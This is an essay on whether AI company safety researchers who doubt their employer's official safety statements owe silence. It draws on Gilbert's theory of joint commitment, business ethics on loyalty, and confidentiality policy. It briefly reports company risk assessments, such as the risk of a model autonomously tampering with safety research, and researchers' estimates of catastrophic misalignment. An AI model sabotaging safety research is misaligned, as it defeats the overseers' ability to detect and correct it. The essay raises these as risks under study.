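# Employee dissent from AI companies' official safety positions: what staff who disbelieve them owe

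## What AI companies say about safety, and how their staff come to disagree

The companies that build the most capable AI systems regularly publish statements about the dangers of those systems and their plans for containing them. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All three employ researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend and stay under human control. Some researchers in the industry doubt what their own employers publish, and a number of them have said so in public, either while still employed or as they left. Whether they owed the company or their colleagues silence is a question about the ethics of groups and employment, and partly about law, and people who agree about the dangers of AI can answer it quite differently.

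### Official positions

An official position is a statement about safety, risk or progress that a company makes in its own name, so a researcher's blog post does not count, even if the researcher is senior.

A clear example of a company's official safety position is OpenAI's announcement on 18 August 2026 that it had slowed the training of its newest models. Its reasons were a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists only "OpenAI" as its author. It ends by saying that the capabilities of the most advanced models are accelerating and that the company's ability to understand, align and secure them "must stay ahead".

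Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, assesses the danger that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, might act on its own inside an organisation in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by tampering with safety research. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so". Three days later it narrowed that last claim to an achievable path to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of failure already found in Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained in a changelog that it had not meant all future alignment risks. By August it had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios'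 *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Some official positions include doubts. Anthropic wrote of AI's impact in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that "we aren't confident it will go well". OpenAI's undated statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, includes the belief that more intelligent models can help to align superintelligent ones, but adds that this is "not yet proven". It ends by inviting comment from people who may not agree with "OpenAI's current position".

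### Where the doubts come from

Whether an employee can dispute a company's safety statement depends a good deal on its verb. OpenAI's "must stay ahead" sets a requirement, and an employee can fully endorse it while expecting the company to miss it. Anthropic's April sentence reported a belief about what the company could achieve, which an employee could think was false. After the correction, there was much less to disagree with.

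At least one senior employee had already published a doubt that bears closely on that sentence. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework under which it wrote the April report. Holden Karnofsky, who had led the development of the new version, posted a long commentary the same day, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It opens with a notice that all the views are Karnofsky's own, not Anthropic's. Karnofsky favoured nearly all of the changes but did not think that either the old policy or the new one "could keep risks bound to low levels on a voluntary basis". This can be consistent with what the company wrote six weeks later, since there might be a path to low risk that no voluntary policy can guarantee. But reconciling the two takes some effort, and a reader of the April introduction alone would not have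 guessed Karnofsky's view.

Other doubts are about future models more than present ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for colleagues in autumn 2025 and published an adapted version that November. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. But people can still read and check what these models do, so success with them is weak evidence about systems whose work is too complex to check.

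In early 2024, Hubinger gave the highest of three estimates, a 20–25% chance of catastrophe, to training that rewards models for results on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gathering money and influence helps. Hubinger also gave a 5–10% chance that models would become misaligned merely from learning to predict ever more text. By late 2025, Hubinger had lowered the latter figure to 1–5%, but still worried most about long-task training, because developers had done too little of it for the danger to have had a real chance to appear. Someone with these views can easily accept a "very low" rating for this year's model but would find it harder to accept a promise about the next several.

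Research can also disappoint the people doing it. Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his colleagues had spent much of 2025 working on how to oversee models on tasks that are hard to grade, had made little progress, and did not really know why.

Companies' official positions also change. An employee who privately rated the risk "low" in April disagreed with Anthropic's published rating, but by August Anthropic had moved its rating much closer to that employee's unchanged view.

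### Belief, acceptance and working assumptions

A person can doubt a proposition and still plan as if it were true. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes belief from acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, to believe that p is to be disposed, when one considers the matter, "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p". To accept that p is to adopt "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p", which means using p as a premise when deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not it feels true.

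The philosophers Margaret Gilbert and Daniel Pilchman quote both definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* and report some objections to the first. Raimo Tuomela replied that the feeling Cohen describes is little more than the thought that p is true. Leslie Stevenson pointed out that a bereaved person can feel that a dead spouse is in the house while knowing that this is false. Belief and acceptance can still be distinguished without referring to feelings, since to believe something is to take it as true, and to accept it is to use it as a premise in making decisions, whether or not one believes it.

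Gilbert and Pilchman give the everyday example of a scientist who provisionally accepts a hypothesis, knowing it is unproven, while working out how to test it. Another example is a trial lawyer who believes the client is guilty but does not accept this when composing the closing argument. They also list the contrasts that philosophers in this debate usually draw between belief and acceptance. Evidence shapes belief, which comes in degrees and can't be produced at will. People choose what to accept for practical purposes, and they can accept something in one setting but not in another. Acceptance has no degrees, because a premise is either part of the plan or not.

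This affects what an employer could reasonably ask. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter considers cases in which someone seems to have a moral reason to believe something against the evidence, and proposes that these cases are really about acceptance. Applied to a company, the proposal would mean that loyalty might give a researcher reason to work from the company's premises, but not to think they are likely to be true.

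A working assumption is a proposition that a group plans by, whether or not its members believe it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out several for Google DeepMind's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches very skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. One is about when AGI will arrive. The group is highly uncertain but finds 2030 plausible, so it concentrates on safety measures that developers could add quickly to current training methods. Staff can work on these measures without believing that AGI will arrive by then.

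Another assumption is continuity, which means that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps if computing power and research effort grow gradually, though they may still grow very fast in calendar time. This lets the group test its methods on each generation of models and leave far more capable systems for later. Shah and colleagues think they would very likely have missed some major problem if a single step led from chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity. The paper's thirty authors almost certainly do not all give continuity the same probability, and the plan does not require them to.

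Cohen went further and held that organisations typically accept premises and pursue goals but do not have beliefs. If an official position expresses only what the company accepts as a basis for planning, then an employee who reports privately doubting it does not contradict the company. That seems too easy, because regulators and customers will read "we believe we have an achievable path" as a forecast by people in a position to know. Gilbert also rejects Cohen's view of groups, and defends a theory on which members of a group can owe one another not to contradict its view, whatever each of them privately thinks.

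### A researcher at 25%

An invented case separates the issues from the details of any one company. A company states, in its own name, that its safety methods will keep pace with its models. A safety researcher at the company thinks there is a 25% chance that they will. The company's statement is a plain prediction, bolder than OpenAI's "must stay ahead".

The researcher may still have good reason to work as though it were true. Suppose there are two projects to choose from. An improvement project would strengthen the company's methods; it helps only if they can keep pace, and in that event it lowers the chance of disaster by 8 percentage points. A fallback project prepares for the methods falling behind; it helps only if they do, and then lowers the chance by 2 points. On the researcher's estimate the improvement project is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 points on average and the fallback project 0.75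 × 2 = 1.5. So the researcher picks the improvement project, and spends the working day reasoning from a premise that is, by the researcher's own lights, probably false. (If the fallback project were worth 3 points in its own scenario, it would win, at 2.25.)

This is not dishonest, and colleagues who know the arithmetic will not feel deceived. The difficulty comes when a journalist, a legislator or a friend asks whether the company's statement is true.

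### Five things the researcher might do

Internal objection is the mildest form of dissent. The researcher tells a manager, or circulates a memo arguing for 25%. Companies encourage this, at least in their written policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect "robust and good faith internal discussion" and asks staff to raise safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not settled.

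Employees who disagree publicly share the same opinion with outsiders while still employed. Karnofsky's commentary came close to this, and Hubinger's essay shows how little can separate public disagreement from the internal kind. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Hubinger and a colleague went further in September 2026.

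People who sign an open letter adopt a common text that perhaps none of them would have written alone. A letter can also protect its signers. About half the signers of the 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Signing does not always mean disagreeing with one's employer. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. OpenAI itself has argued for international coordination that could include slowing development, so that safety and alignment "can keep pace".

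Criticism from former employees draws the most attention, as when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September. Former employees no longer speak as staff, but they may still be bound by promises they made while working there.

Disclosure differs from all of these because it reveals confidential information, such as an unreleased test result or the contents of a private meeting, whereas dissent states a contrary opinion. A researcher who says publicly "I put it at 25%" is dissenting, but reveals only a personal view. Hubinger's essay gave several thousand words of reasons and percentages without relying on company secrets. An employee can also disclose without dissenting, for example by leaking a launch date while agreeing with the company on everything.

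An October 2024 version of OpenAI's policy listed leaks as security misconduct, under a separate heading from breaches of AI safety rules. The 2024 letter made a similar distinction. It asked for a culture of open criticism with allowances for trade secrets, as TechRepublic summarised it, and made a separate request on behalf of people who share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

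Sharing an opinion can sometimes reveal confidential information. Outsiders care about the researcher's 25% estimate partly because the researcher has seen things they have not, and if it dropped to 5% the week after a secret test, they could infer something about the result. But this is unusual. Most dissent about whether safety methods will keep pace can rest on published research and the speaker's own judgement, so the reasons for keeping secrets don't by themselves justify staying silent about such doubts.

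### What divides the answers

The arguments about the researcher differ on four points, one of which is whether the researcher has any obligation to support the company's sentence about keeping pace. Other people at the company wrote and approved it, quite possibly without asking the safety staff, and it is not obvious why anyone would owe support to a statement that others made.

If there is an obligation, it might forbid a researcher only from saying flatly that "our methods will not keep pace", as though speaking for the company. Or it might also forbid "personally, I put it at 25%", in which case the researcher would have to avoid the question whenever anyone asked.

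The harm the public could suffer from believing the company can outweigh even a real duty to colleagues, and the researcher's own estimate implies that this harm could be very large.

Signing a promise not to criticise the company could give a researcher a duty that they didn't have just by being on staff. Resigning might end whatever they owed as a member of the group, but a contract can make the promise last for years after they leave.

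## The joint-commitment argument for not contradicting the group

An employee who has never signed a promise about criticism may still owe it to colleagues not to contradict the company's position. Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, has argued since the late 1980s that when people form a view together, each owes it to the others not to contradict that view, even if nobody made a promise or believes the view. Most of Gilbert's examples involve couples, walkers or strangers on a train, but they are meant to show something about groups in general, and Gilbert and Pilchman describe a member's duty as keeping to "the company line". If the theory applies to a company's safety statement, a researcher who flatly denies the statement deprives colleagues of something they have a right to, even when the researcher is correct.

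### What it is for a group to believe something

On the obvious account of group belief, a group believes that p if all or most of its members do. Philosophers call such accounts summative, because they add up the attitudes of individuals. Anthony Quinton held that to call the industrial working class determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. Cohen, whose distinction between belief and acceptance came up earlier, held much the same view. Gilbert (1987) argued in *Modelling collective belief* that summative accounts misdescribe what people ordinarily mean, and has defended an alternative ever since.

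Gilbert and Pilchman make the case with a conversation about the weather. Joe meets Karen and says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen says yes to be agreeable. They then meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems to be right, whatever she and Joe privately think of the weather.

A better-known example comes from Gilbert's *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), and Townsend's *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) quotes it at length. Roz thinks that one country is never justified in taking up arms against another. Mark forcefully asserts that a defensive war can be justified. Roz would rather not argue, so she says "Yes, indeed". Gilbert thinks either of them could now properly say "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable". This would be so even if Mark had some reason for asserting the opposite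 of his own opinion, in which case the pair would collectively believe something that neither of them personally believes.

Mark's complaint against Roz does not depend on her having been insincere. Suppose she had told him that she had doubts but was willing to let it stand as their view. If she then told Fred, without qualification, that no war is ever justifiable, Mark could still protest that this was not what the two of them had settled on, though he could not accuse her of hiding her opinion.

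Counting how many members hold a belief also fails in the other direction, because they can all hold it without holding it together. If everyone in an office privately thinks the new building is ugly, and one of them calls it beautiful, their shared opinion alone gives the others no grounds for complaint. As Gilbert and Pilchman put it, the prevalence of a belief is not enough to give people obligations to one another to express it, or at least not to deny it. People who hold a view together do seem to have such obligations, and Gilbert wants an account of group belief that explains why.

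So polling an AI company's staff would be the wrong way to find out its position. If most of its safety researchers said in a survey that the keeping-pace sentence was probably false, that would be alarming, but the company could still hold the position. And even if every employee privately agreed with the sentence, that agreement would not oblige anyone to defend it.

### From one person's decision to a joint commitment

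Gilbert (2015) builds the alternative from an individual's decision. In *Joint Commitment*, she describes Sophia, who decides to have lunch at the Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. When Sophia notices, she scolds herself. She has made a mistake of some kind, even if she chose the café on a whim and it has nothing in particular to recommend it. Until she changes her mind, her decision gives her sufficient reason to go there, other things being equal. Gilbert calls this a personal commitment. Sophia made it alone, told nobody, and can cancel it alone whenever she likes.

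A joint commitment is the same sort of constraint, except that two or more people create it together and it binds them as one. When Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's", each openly expresses readiness to be jointly committed with the other to dancing together. This is common knowledge between them, meaning roughly that it is entirely out in the open. Gilbert thinks that, in the basic case, this is enough to create a joint commitment.

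In *Life in Groups* (2023), Gilbert treats each person's expression of readiness as unconditional. Bob and Lily both understand that the commitment will exist once everyone has expressed readiness and not before, so neither needs to state that condition. The natural alternative, in which each says "I'm in if you are," would leave two conditional statements, and somebody would still have to make the next move.

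A joint commitment doesn't have to be put into words either. If Maria is struggling to get a heavy suitcase into her car and Isaac runs over to help, the two may be jointly committed to loading it without having spoken. The commitment also doesn't require good motives or much freedom. According to Gilbert, people can be ready in the relevant sense because of a threat, as long as they would rather make the commitment than suffer the penalty. So Roz's wish to avoid an argument is enough, and presumably so is an employee's wish to keep a job. Gilbert and Pilchman also mention people who just want the discussion to end, or who hope to curry favour with somebody powerful.

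A joint commitment differs most clearly from a pair of personal ones in how it ends. If Bob and Lily had each merely decided to dance, either could drop the plan by changing their mind. Once they are jointly committed, both must agree to call it off, unless some background understanding allows one of them to do it. The parties can also authorise someone, such as a leader, to create further commitments for them all. This is how a statement from a communications office might bind a safety researcher who never saw the draft.

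Gilbert calls jointly committed people a "plural subject", but denies that their commitment creates a group mind or any new centre of consciousness. Bob and Lily are still just two people, each of whom now has a reason to act that neither can remove alone.

### Believing as a body

A group collectively believes that p exactly when its members are "jointly committed to believe that p as a body". This means they are jointly committed to emulate, through what each of them says and does, a single person who believes that p. Suppose Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing as a body that Joe is a brilliant mathematician. If Joe tells Betty that he is about to prove an important theorem, Gilbert says she must not react with amazement or make a disparaging remark, at least when the two of them are talking together.

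The demands of a joint commitment depend on what the group believes. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that a collective belief in the big bang may limit someone's freedom to doubt the theory in public but will hardly affect what else they do. A collective belief that smoking is bad constrains members' smoking as well as their speech. A company's belief that its safety methods will keep pace is closer to the belief about smoking. A single person who held it would probably put most of their effort into improving those methods, so a researcher who quietly moved resources to a fallback project might violate the commitment without saying anything. But someone can believe the methods will keep pace and still want a fallback, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

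Gilbert also requires a party to avoid only unqualified contradiction in the relevant contexts. A party can still express disagreement by starting with something like "personally", so Roz never has to pretend that she has changed her mind about war.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is belief. Those Gilbert calls rejectionists hold that it is really acceptance, since people like Roz go along with a proposition for reasons unrelated to its truth. Gilbert and Pilchman reply with an example of six strangers in a train compartment. One says that it is far too stuffy, and the others murmur their agreement. The six now collectively believe that it is too stuffy, and having this belief is what makes them a group. But accepting a proposition involves choosing to accept it, and a group that didn't exist a moment ago can't have chosen anything. So at least some collective beliefs are not acceptances.

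This is ingenious, though a rejectionist could reply that the six people's individual choices were the only choices made. The dispute matters little here, because both sides agree that people do bind themselves in this way and disagree about what to call it.

Townsend raises a difficulty that matters more for a company. The members of a tobacco company might jointly commit themselves to believing as a body that smoking does not cause cancer because they see that the belief would be good for business, without ever asking whether it is true. Townsend finds it strange to say that such a company believes that smoking is harmless, and proposes instead that people collectively believe that p when they are jointly committed "to p as true", which requires them to have settled whether p is true. Townsend accepts that Roz and Mark would probably fail this test.

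Under the amended definition, members must still speak and act in line with the group's view, but if someone challenges them on whether p is true, they also owe that person reasons that bear on its truth. A company that had really settled whether its safety methods would keep pace would therefore owe the researcher at 25% an answer to the researcher's evidence. If the company instead adopted the sentence because customers wanted reassurance, then by Townsend's standard it has no such belief, although its staff may still have committed themselves to talking as if it did.

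### The rights of the other parties

If Jake and Sue are jointly committed, that alone obligates each to the other to act accordingly. Each has a right to the other's conformity. Gilbert calls this a demand-right because it is the standing to demand the action beforehand and to rebuke the other person if it does not happen. Her sense of "demand" is narrower than the everyday one, in which a robber with a gun demands money even though he presumably has no standing to do so.

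On Gilbert's view, only the parties to a commitment have the standing to rebuke someone for breaking it. Joshua Andersen illustrates this in *Can a wise society be free?* with a promise that Tom makes to Sally. If Tom breaks it, Sally has the standing to rebuke him, and John, who was not a party to the promise, does not. John can still think badly of Tom and say so, but he isn't demanding something that Tom owed him.

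Gilbert allows that someone can have a right to an action and still be wrong, in the circumstances, to insist on it. If a researcher contradicts the company, their colleagues might all have the standing to complain, but it might still be mean or foolish for any of them to do so.

Gilbert's main argument for invoking joint commitments is what the 2015 paper calls the rights argument. Its first premise is that certain social phenomena, including agreements, shared actions and collective beliefs, always come with demand-rights. A party may choose not to enforce such a right, but still has it for as long as the agreement or belief lasts. The second premise is that joint commitments generate such rights. If Anna says "Don't walk away!" to Marco and he asks what business it is of hers, she can answer that they jointly committed themselves to waiting there until Roberta arrived, which puts her in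 a position to call him to order. The third premise is that nothing else explains the rights as well. If all three are true, joint commitments are present wherever these phenomena are.

Gilbert works through the argument only for agreements and says the same can be done for the others. But agreements are the easy case, because almost everyone grants that if Anna and Marco agreed to wait until six, each can hold the other to it. It is much less obvious that Joe has a right against Karen because she murmured "Yes, indeed" about the weather.

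The evidence here is mostly about how people behave. They rebuke one another for contradicting what "we" said, as if they were entitled to. I think most readers will recognise this behaviour, and it needs explaining.

 

But the rebukes might equally show that people dislike being embarrassed in front of Fred.

### What kind of "ought" this is

Gilbert says that the "ought" that comes with a joint commitment is not specifically moral, so her claim is weaker than a claim about moral duty. It is the same kind of "ought" that Sophia went against on her way to lunch. Anyone who acts against it is, on Gilbert's account, at fault, other things being equal. So a researcher who contradicts a collective belief gives colleagues grounds for complaint, but may or may not have acted immorally.

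This "ought" is still fairly hard to override. Gilbert calls it exclusionary because some considerations, including a person's contrary inclinations, do not count against it at all. It therefore carries no weight that the researcher is sick of the official position or would enjoy being known for independence of mind. But Gilbert allows that moral considerations can have weight, and that they can be decisive if conforming would be impermissible or have dire enough consequences.

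Gilbert holds that the parties to an agreement have demand-rights whatever they agreed to do, though the content of the agreement affects whether they ought, all things considered, to keep it. If five colleagues agreed to keep quiet about a dangerous test result, each would have the standing to demand silence from the other four, even though all five might be morally required to speak.

The obligation is also owed to particular people. On Gilbert's account, only the other parties to the joint commitment have a right to the researcher's conformity, and only they can waive it, not a journalist, a customer or a rival company. If the colleagues who share the position tell the researcher to speak freely, contradicting it no longer breaches the obligation.

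### Assurance and shared intention as rival explanations

Two other well-known theories would explain much of the same behaviour without joint commitments. One is T. M. Scanlon's account of promising in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which traces the obligation to a moral principle about assurance. If Marco deliberately leads Anna to expect that he will wait, knowing that she wants to be sure of it, and both understand all this, then he must wait unless Anna releases him or something special justifies his leaving. The principle refers only to individuals and what they have led one another to expect.

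On this approach, a researcher who had assured colleagues of a united front, say in a negotiation with a regulator, would owe them one if they were counting on it.

Gilbert gives two brief replies to explanations of this type. First, even if people are morally required to do what others expect of them, Gilbert doubts that this gives those others a right to demand it. Gilbert describes regularly giving food to a homeless person, who comes to rely on it. That may create a moral reason to continue, but Gilbert never decided or promised to. Second, expectations usually accompany an agreement without being part of it. Even if Marco is so unreliable that Anna never expected him to stay, she can still hold him to their agreement.

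The second reply seems better. Under Scanlon's principle, only Anna can release Marco, and that power seems to be a large part of a right. But the case of unreliable Marco is a problem for any theory based on expectation, because his agreement seems to bind him however little she trusts him.

The two theories treat the researcher's earlier conduct differently. If a researcher told the company at the job interview that its optimism was misplaced and that they intended to keep saying so, Scanlon would find no assurance of silence. When people have come to rely on someone who never assured them of anything, Scanlon asks only for reasonable steps to protect them from loss, and a timely warning may be enough. For Gilbert, a warning can prevent a joint commitment from forming, but it can't cancel an existing one. A researcher who went along with the position for two years and then gave a month's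 notice of dissent would still need the others' agreement.

The other rival is Michael Bratman's theory of shared intention. For Bratman, two people share an intention to paint a house when each intends that they paint it together, their plans for doing so fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. People who plan this way generally acquire obligations, because they generally give each other assurances. But those obligations come from ordinary morality and are not part of the shared intention itself. Two people could paint together even after each had said they were free to quit at any time.

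Gilbert thinks this leaves out something essential, and supports her view with an example much like that of Roz and Mark. Ned and Olive agree to walk to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned realises that he will only make it halfway, but he doesn't tell Olive. Olive may have realised the same about herself. If she has, neither of them now intends to reach the top, but Gilbert judges that together they still intend to. If Gilbert is right, a shared intention cannot consist of matching personal ones.

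The philosopher Seumas Miller, whose own theory Gilbert criticises, disputes this in a review of her 2014 collection *Joint Commitment*. Miller thinks that Ned and Olive no longer share an intention but still have an agreement, which is the obvious source of any rights and obligations between them, so a joint commitment isn't needed to explain them. He also finds it hard to say what sort of obligation a joint commitment is supposed to create, since Gilbert denies that the obligation is moral and it doesn't reduce to law, convention or friendship either.

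In Miller's own examples, two strangers, John and Mary, are locked in adjoining hotel rooms with no way to communicate. A device in the wall will give each of them a bar of chocolate if both insert a key within five minutes, and each knows that the other knows this and wants the chocolate. If a fly distracts John and he misses the deadline, Mary will be irritated, but he has not violated any right of hers, even though Miller counts what they were trying to do as a joint action. In the second example, the device is a bomb that both keys are needed to defuse. John and Mary immediately acquire serious obligations, still without having communicated, because lives are at stake.

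Gilbert could reasonably answer that the strangers never openly expressed readiness for anything, so they were not acting together in her sense. The chocolate example may then be just a disagreement about the word "joint". The bomb example is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use Gilbert's theory to keep employees quiet, because it suggests that the serious obligations between people who work together depend on what they are working for. A researcher would then have reason not to undermine the company's statement to the extent that it served something worth protecting, and its being "ours" would add little.

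Agreements remain the best evidence for Gilbert's view. They bind even people who expect nothing of each other, and seem to do so whether or not the goal is worthwhile. The evidence is weaker for collective beliefs that nobody explicitly agreed to, because assurance, embarrassment and the value of the common project can explain many of the rebukes people get for contradicting the group.

### Collective belief as a brake on science

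In "Collective Belief and Scientific Change" (2000), Gilbert argued that scientific communities have collective beliefs and that the resulting obligations can hold science back. Andersen (2017), in *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, quotes her as saying that these obligations can inhibit a scientist from "pursuing spontaneous doubt about the group view" and incline people to ignore contrary evidence. Scientists who contradict the group risk a rebuke or even ostracism. Discussing the same essay in *Collective Beliefs and the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, Gaboardi (2025) notes that they may also worry about the group itself, since an open denial might cause a crisis or break the group up.

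This could go wrong in a safety team. Suppose ten researchers each privately come to doubt that the company's methods will keep pace. If all ten keep to the official position in every meeting, none of them learns that the other nine have doubts. Each would gladly drop the position, but it stays because dropping it requires everyone's agreement.

Weatherall and Gilbert (2015), in *Collective Belief, Kuhn, and the String Theory Community*, apply the idea to physicists working on string theory, an attempt at a fundamental theory of physics. They rely on *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), in which the physicist Lee Smolin complained that the community had unusually uniform opinions and little interest in outsiders' work. Weatherall and Gilbert argue that a joint commitment among string theorists would explain these features well. It would, but Smolin was a critic of the field, and a shared education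 or a shared judgement about the evidence could produce much the same features.

Line Edslev Andersen raises this sort of objection. Gilbert had suggested that outsiders often bring about scientific change because they are party to few of a community's commitments. Andersen explains it more simply, without appealing to anyone's obligations. Scientists learn during their training to see things in certain ways, so people with a different education have an advantage when a problem calls for a different way of looking at it. The data that might decide between the two explanations are hard to interpret.

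Andersen accepts that small groups such as research teams form collective beliefs, but thinks that whole scientific communities rarely do. By the time a community is ready to adopt a view, experts have usually tested it and most members already believe it, so they have little motive to make a joint commitment to it as well. Much of their work will also depend on it, so contrary evidence would be unwelcome with or without a joint commitment, and any extra resistance the commitment caused would be very hard to detect.

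If collective beliefs really are everywhere, Gilbert faces a further problem. Scientists would also be jointly committed to the norms of research, including the norm of sharing counterevidence with colleagues. A scientist who found evidence against the group's belief would have to breach either that norm or the commitment to the belief, and Andersen sees no reason to assume that the scientist would breach the norm. A chapter in Wray (2024) likewise argues that the weight of the evidence constrains how groups revise their beliefs more than joint commitments do.

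Some resistance to change may even be useful. Gaboardi draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists' commitment to a shared framework leads them to investigate a narrow range of problems in a depth they would otherwise never attempt. That work also reveals the anomalies that eventually lead them to abandon the framework. A safety team might similarly learn more by testing one method until it fails than by reconsidering its choice of method every month, but only if people report the failures.

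Andersen allows an exception for the case that most resembles a company. In 1994 the US National Institutes of Health held a conference on diagnosing and treating ulcers, where a panel of 14 heard 22 researchers and then issued a consensus statement. The panel members probably did not all agree with everything in it, but they had a reason to let it stand as their common view, because doctors and the public needed one. Andersen thinks it plausible that the statement also expressed a collective belief of the wider research community, but doubts that it slowed science much, since its first page described it as a "snapshot in time".

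AI companies also write their safety statements for outsiders, so they have the motive that Andersen finds missing in most of science. Her simpler explanation could still account for much of the agreement within a safety team, whose members often share training and methods. A team that keeps quiet out of obligation looks the same from outside as one whose members actually agree, but a colleague who spoke up would be breaking a commitment to the rest only in the first case.

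## The employer's argument: loyalty, confidentiality and a single public position

Employers wanted staff to keep their disagreements private long before anyone wrote about joint commitments. In a 1971 speech James Roche, then chairman of General Motors, complained that critics of business were encouraging employees to be disloyal. He thought this was a tactic for "spreading disunity and creating conflict", whether the critics called it whistleblowing or professional responsibility. Few executives would put it that way now, but there are better arguments for a similar conclusion, and they don't require the researcher to be party to anything the company believes.

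### Loyalty to a company

Business ethicists disagree about whether employees can owe a company loyalty. Ronald Duska argued in "Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty" (1985) that they cannot. For Duska, loyalty involves being willing to make sacrifices without expecting a reward, as people do in families. He argued that a company has no claim to that kind of sacrifice because a business relationship exists for what each side gets out of it.

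Robert Larmer replied in a 1992 paper with the same title. Larmer thought employees could owe their employers loyalty, which Larmer took to mean acting in what they have good reason to believe are the employer's best interests. Larmer also thought that wrongdoing is not in the wrongdoer's best interests, so on this view an employee who exposes it may be acting loyally.

Some AI researchers clearly feel loyal. A week after OpenAI dismissed them in autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's mission had been central to their lives. But loyalty in Larmer's sense doesn't require silence. A researcher who gives the company's methods a 25% chance of keeping pace could reasonably think the company would be better off correcting its statement now than explaining it after a disaster.

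Managers can answer that deciding what is good for the company is their job. That is fair, but it means the employer needs another reason why staff should leave public statements to management.

### Pay and access on known terms

One argument for the employer's position is that the researcher agreed to the arrangement. They applied for the job and accepted a salary, shares and access to models that hardly anyone outside the company has seen. In return, the company asked for discretion, among other things. This argument is stronger for researchers than for a miner in a town with one mine, because people with their skills can usually find other work.

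The strength of the employer's argument depends on what staff agreed to. OpenAI's current policy on raising concerns (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets. The company's confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except where they have a legal right to. This rule restricts disclosure, so it doesn't stop the researcher from giving a journalist the 25% estimate. A company could ask staff for an explicit promise not to criticise it, but if it hasn't, it can't claim that they agreed to one.

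Employees also have to know the terms. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct OpenAI treated as normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next, everyone there would have to guess what was allowed. OpenAI says they broke its existing policies.

Official positions can also change after people join. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that reviewed nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when they approach certain dangers. Someone who joined because of such a pledge did not thereby agree to defend its replacement.

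### Frank debate behind closed doors

Suppose ten people meet to decide whether the company should publish the sentence about keeping pace. If any of them might describe the meeting to a journalist the next day, the cautious ones will say less and write down less. Companies also have a legal reason to worry. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that evidence that a company knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly could help establish negligence in court. So a company that leaks a lot might know less about its own risks, which people worried about safety should not want either.

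OpenAI appealed to this kind of trust when it dismissed the three researchers. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson accused them of "breaking the trust essential to our work".

But the need for candour is mainly a reason to keep colleagues' remarks confidential. A researcher can give an opinion they held before the meeting without revealing who argued for what or any results the group discussed.

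Fear of punishment can also make people less candid. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI staff had been able to raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and their dispute with OpenAI was about how they handled information, not about their opinions. Still, people who can't tell which conversations could get them fired will probably be more careful in all of them, including the internal ones the company wants to protect.

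### "Disagree and commit"

Managers have long held that people who lose an argument should still help carry out the decision. Andrew Grove, then president of Intel, wrote in *High Output Management* (1983) that everyone involved should fully support a group's decision, even if they disagreed with it. People often credit the phrase "disagree and commit" to Scott McNealy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Amazon later put the phrase in its leadership principles.

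Jeff Bezos gave the best-known account of "disagree and commit" in his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2016. His main concern was speed. He argued that a leader who is convinced of something but can't get consensus should ask the others to gamble on it, instead of arguing until everyone is worn down.

Bezos's example was a series Amazon Studios wanted to make. He told the team he doubted it would be interesting enough. He also thought it would be complicated to produce and that the business terms weren't very good. The team disagreed. He wrote back straight away that he would disagree and commit, and that he hoped it would become the most watched thing they had ever made. He pointed out that he had given the team his honest view and a chance to weigh it before he went along with theirs.

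Employers have a strong case for expecting staff to work fully on plans they oppose. If opponents of a plan work on it half-heartedly and it fails, nobody learns whether the plan or the effort was at fault. This matters especially to a safety team testing a method.

In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) asks staff who don't fully agree with an outcome to consider whether the decision was well meant, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is a modest request, and staff can meet it without saying they agree.

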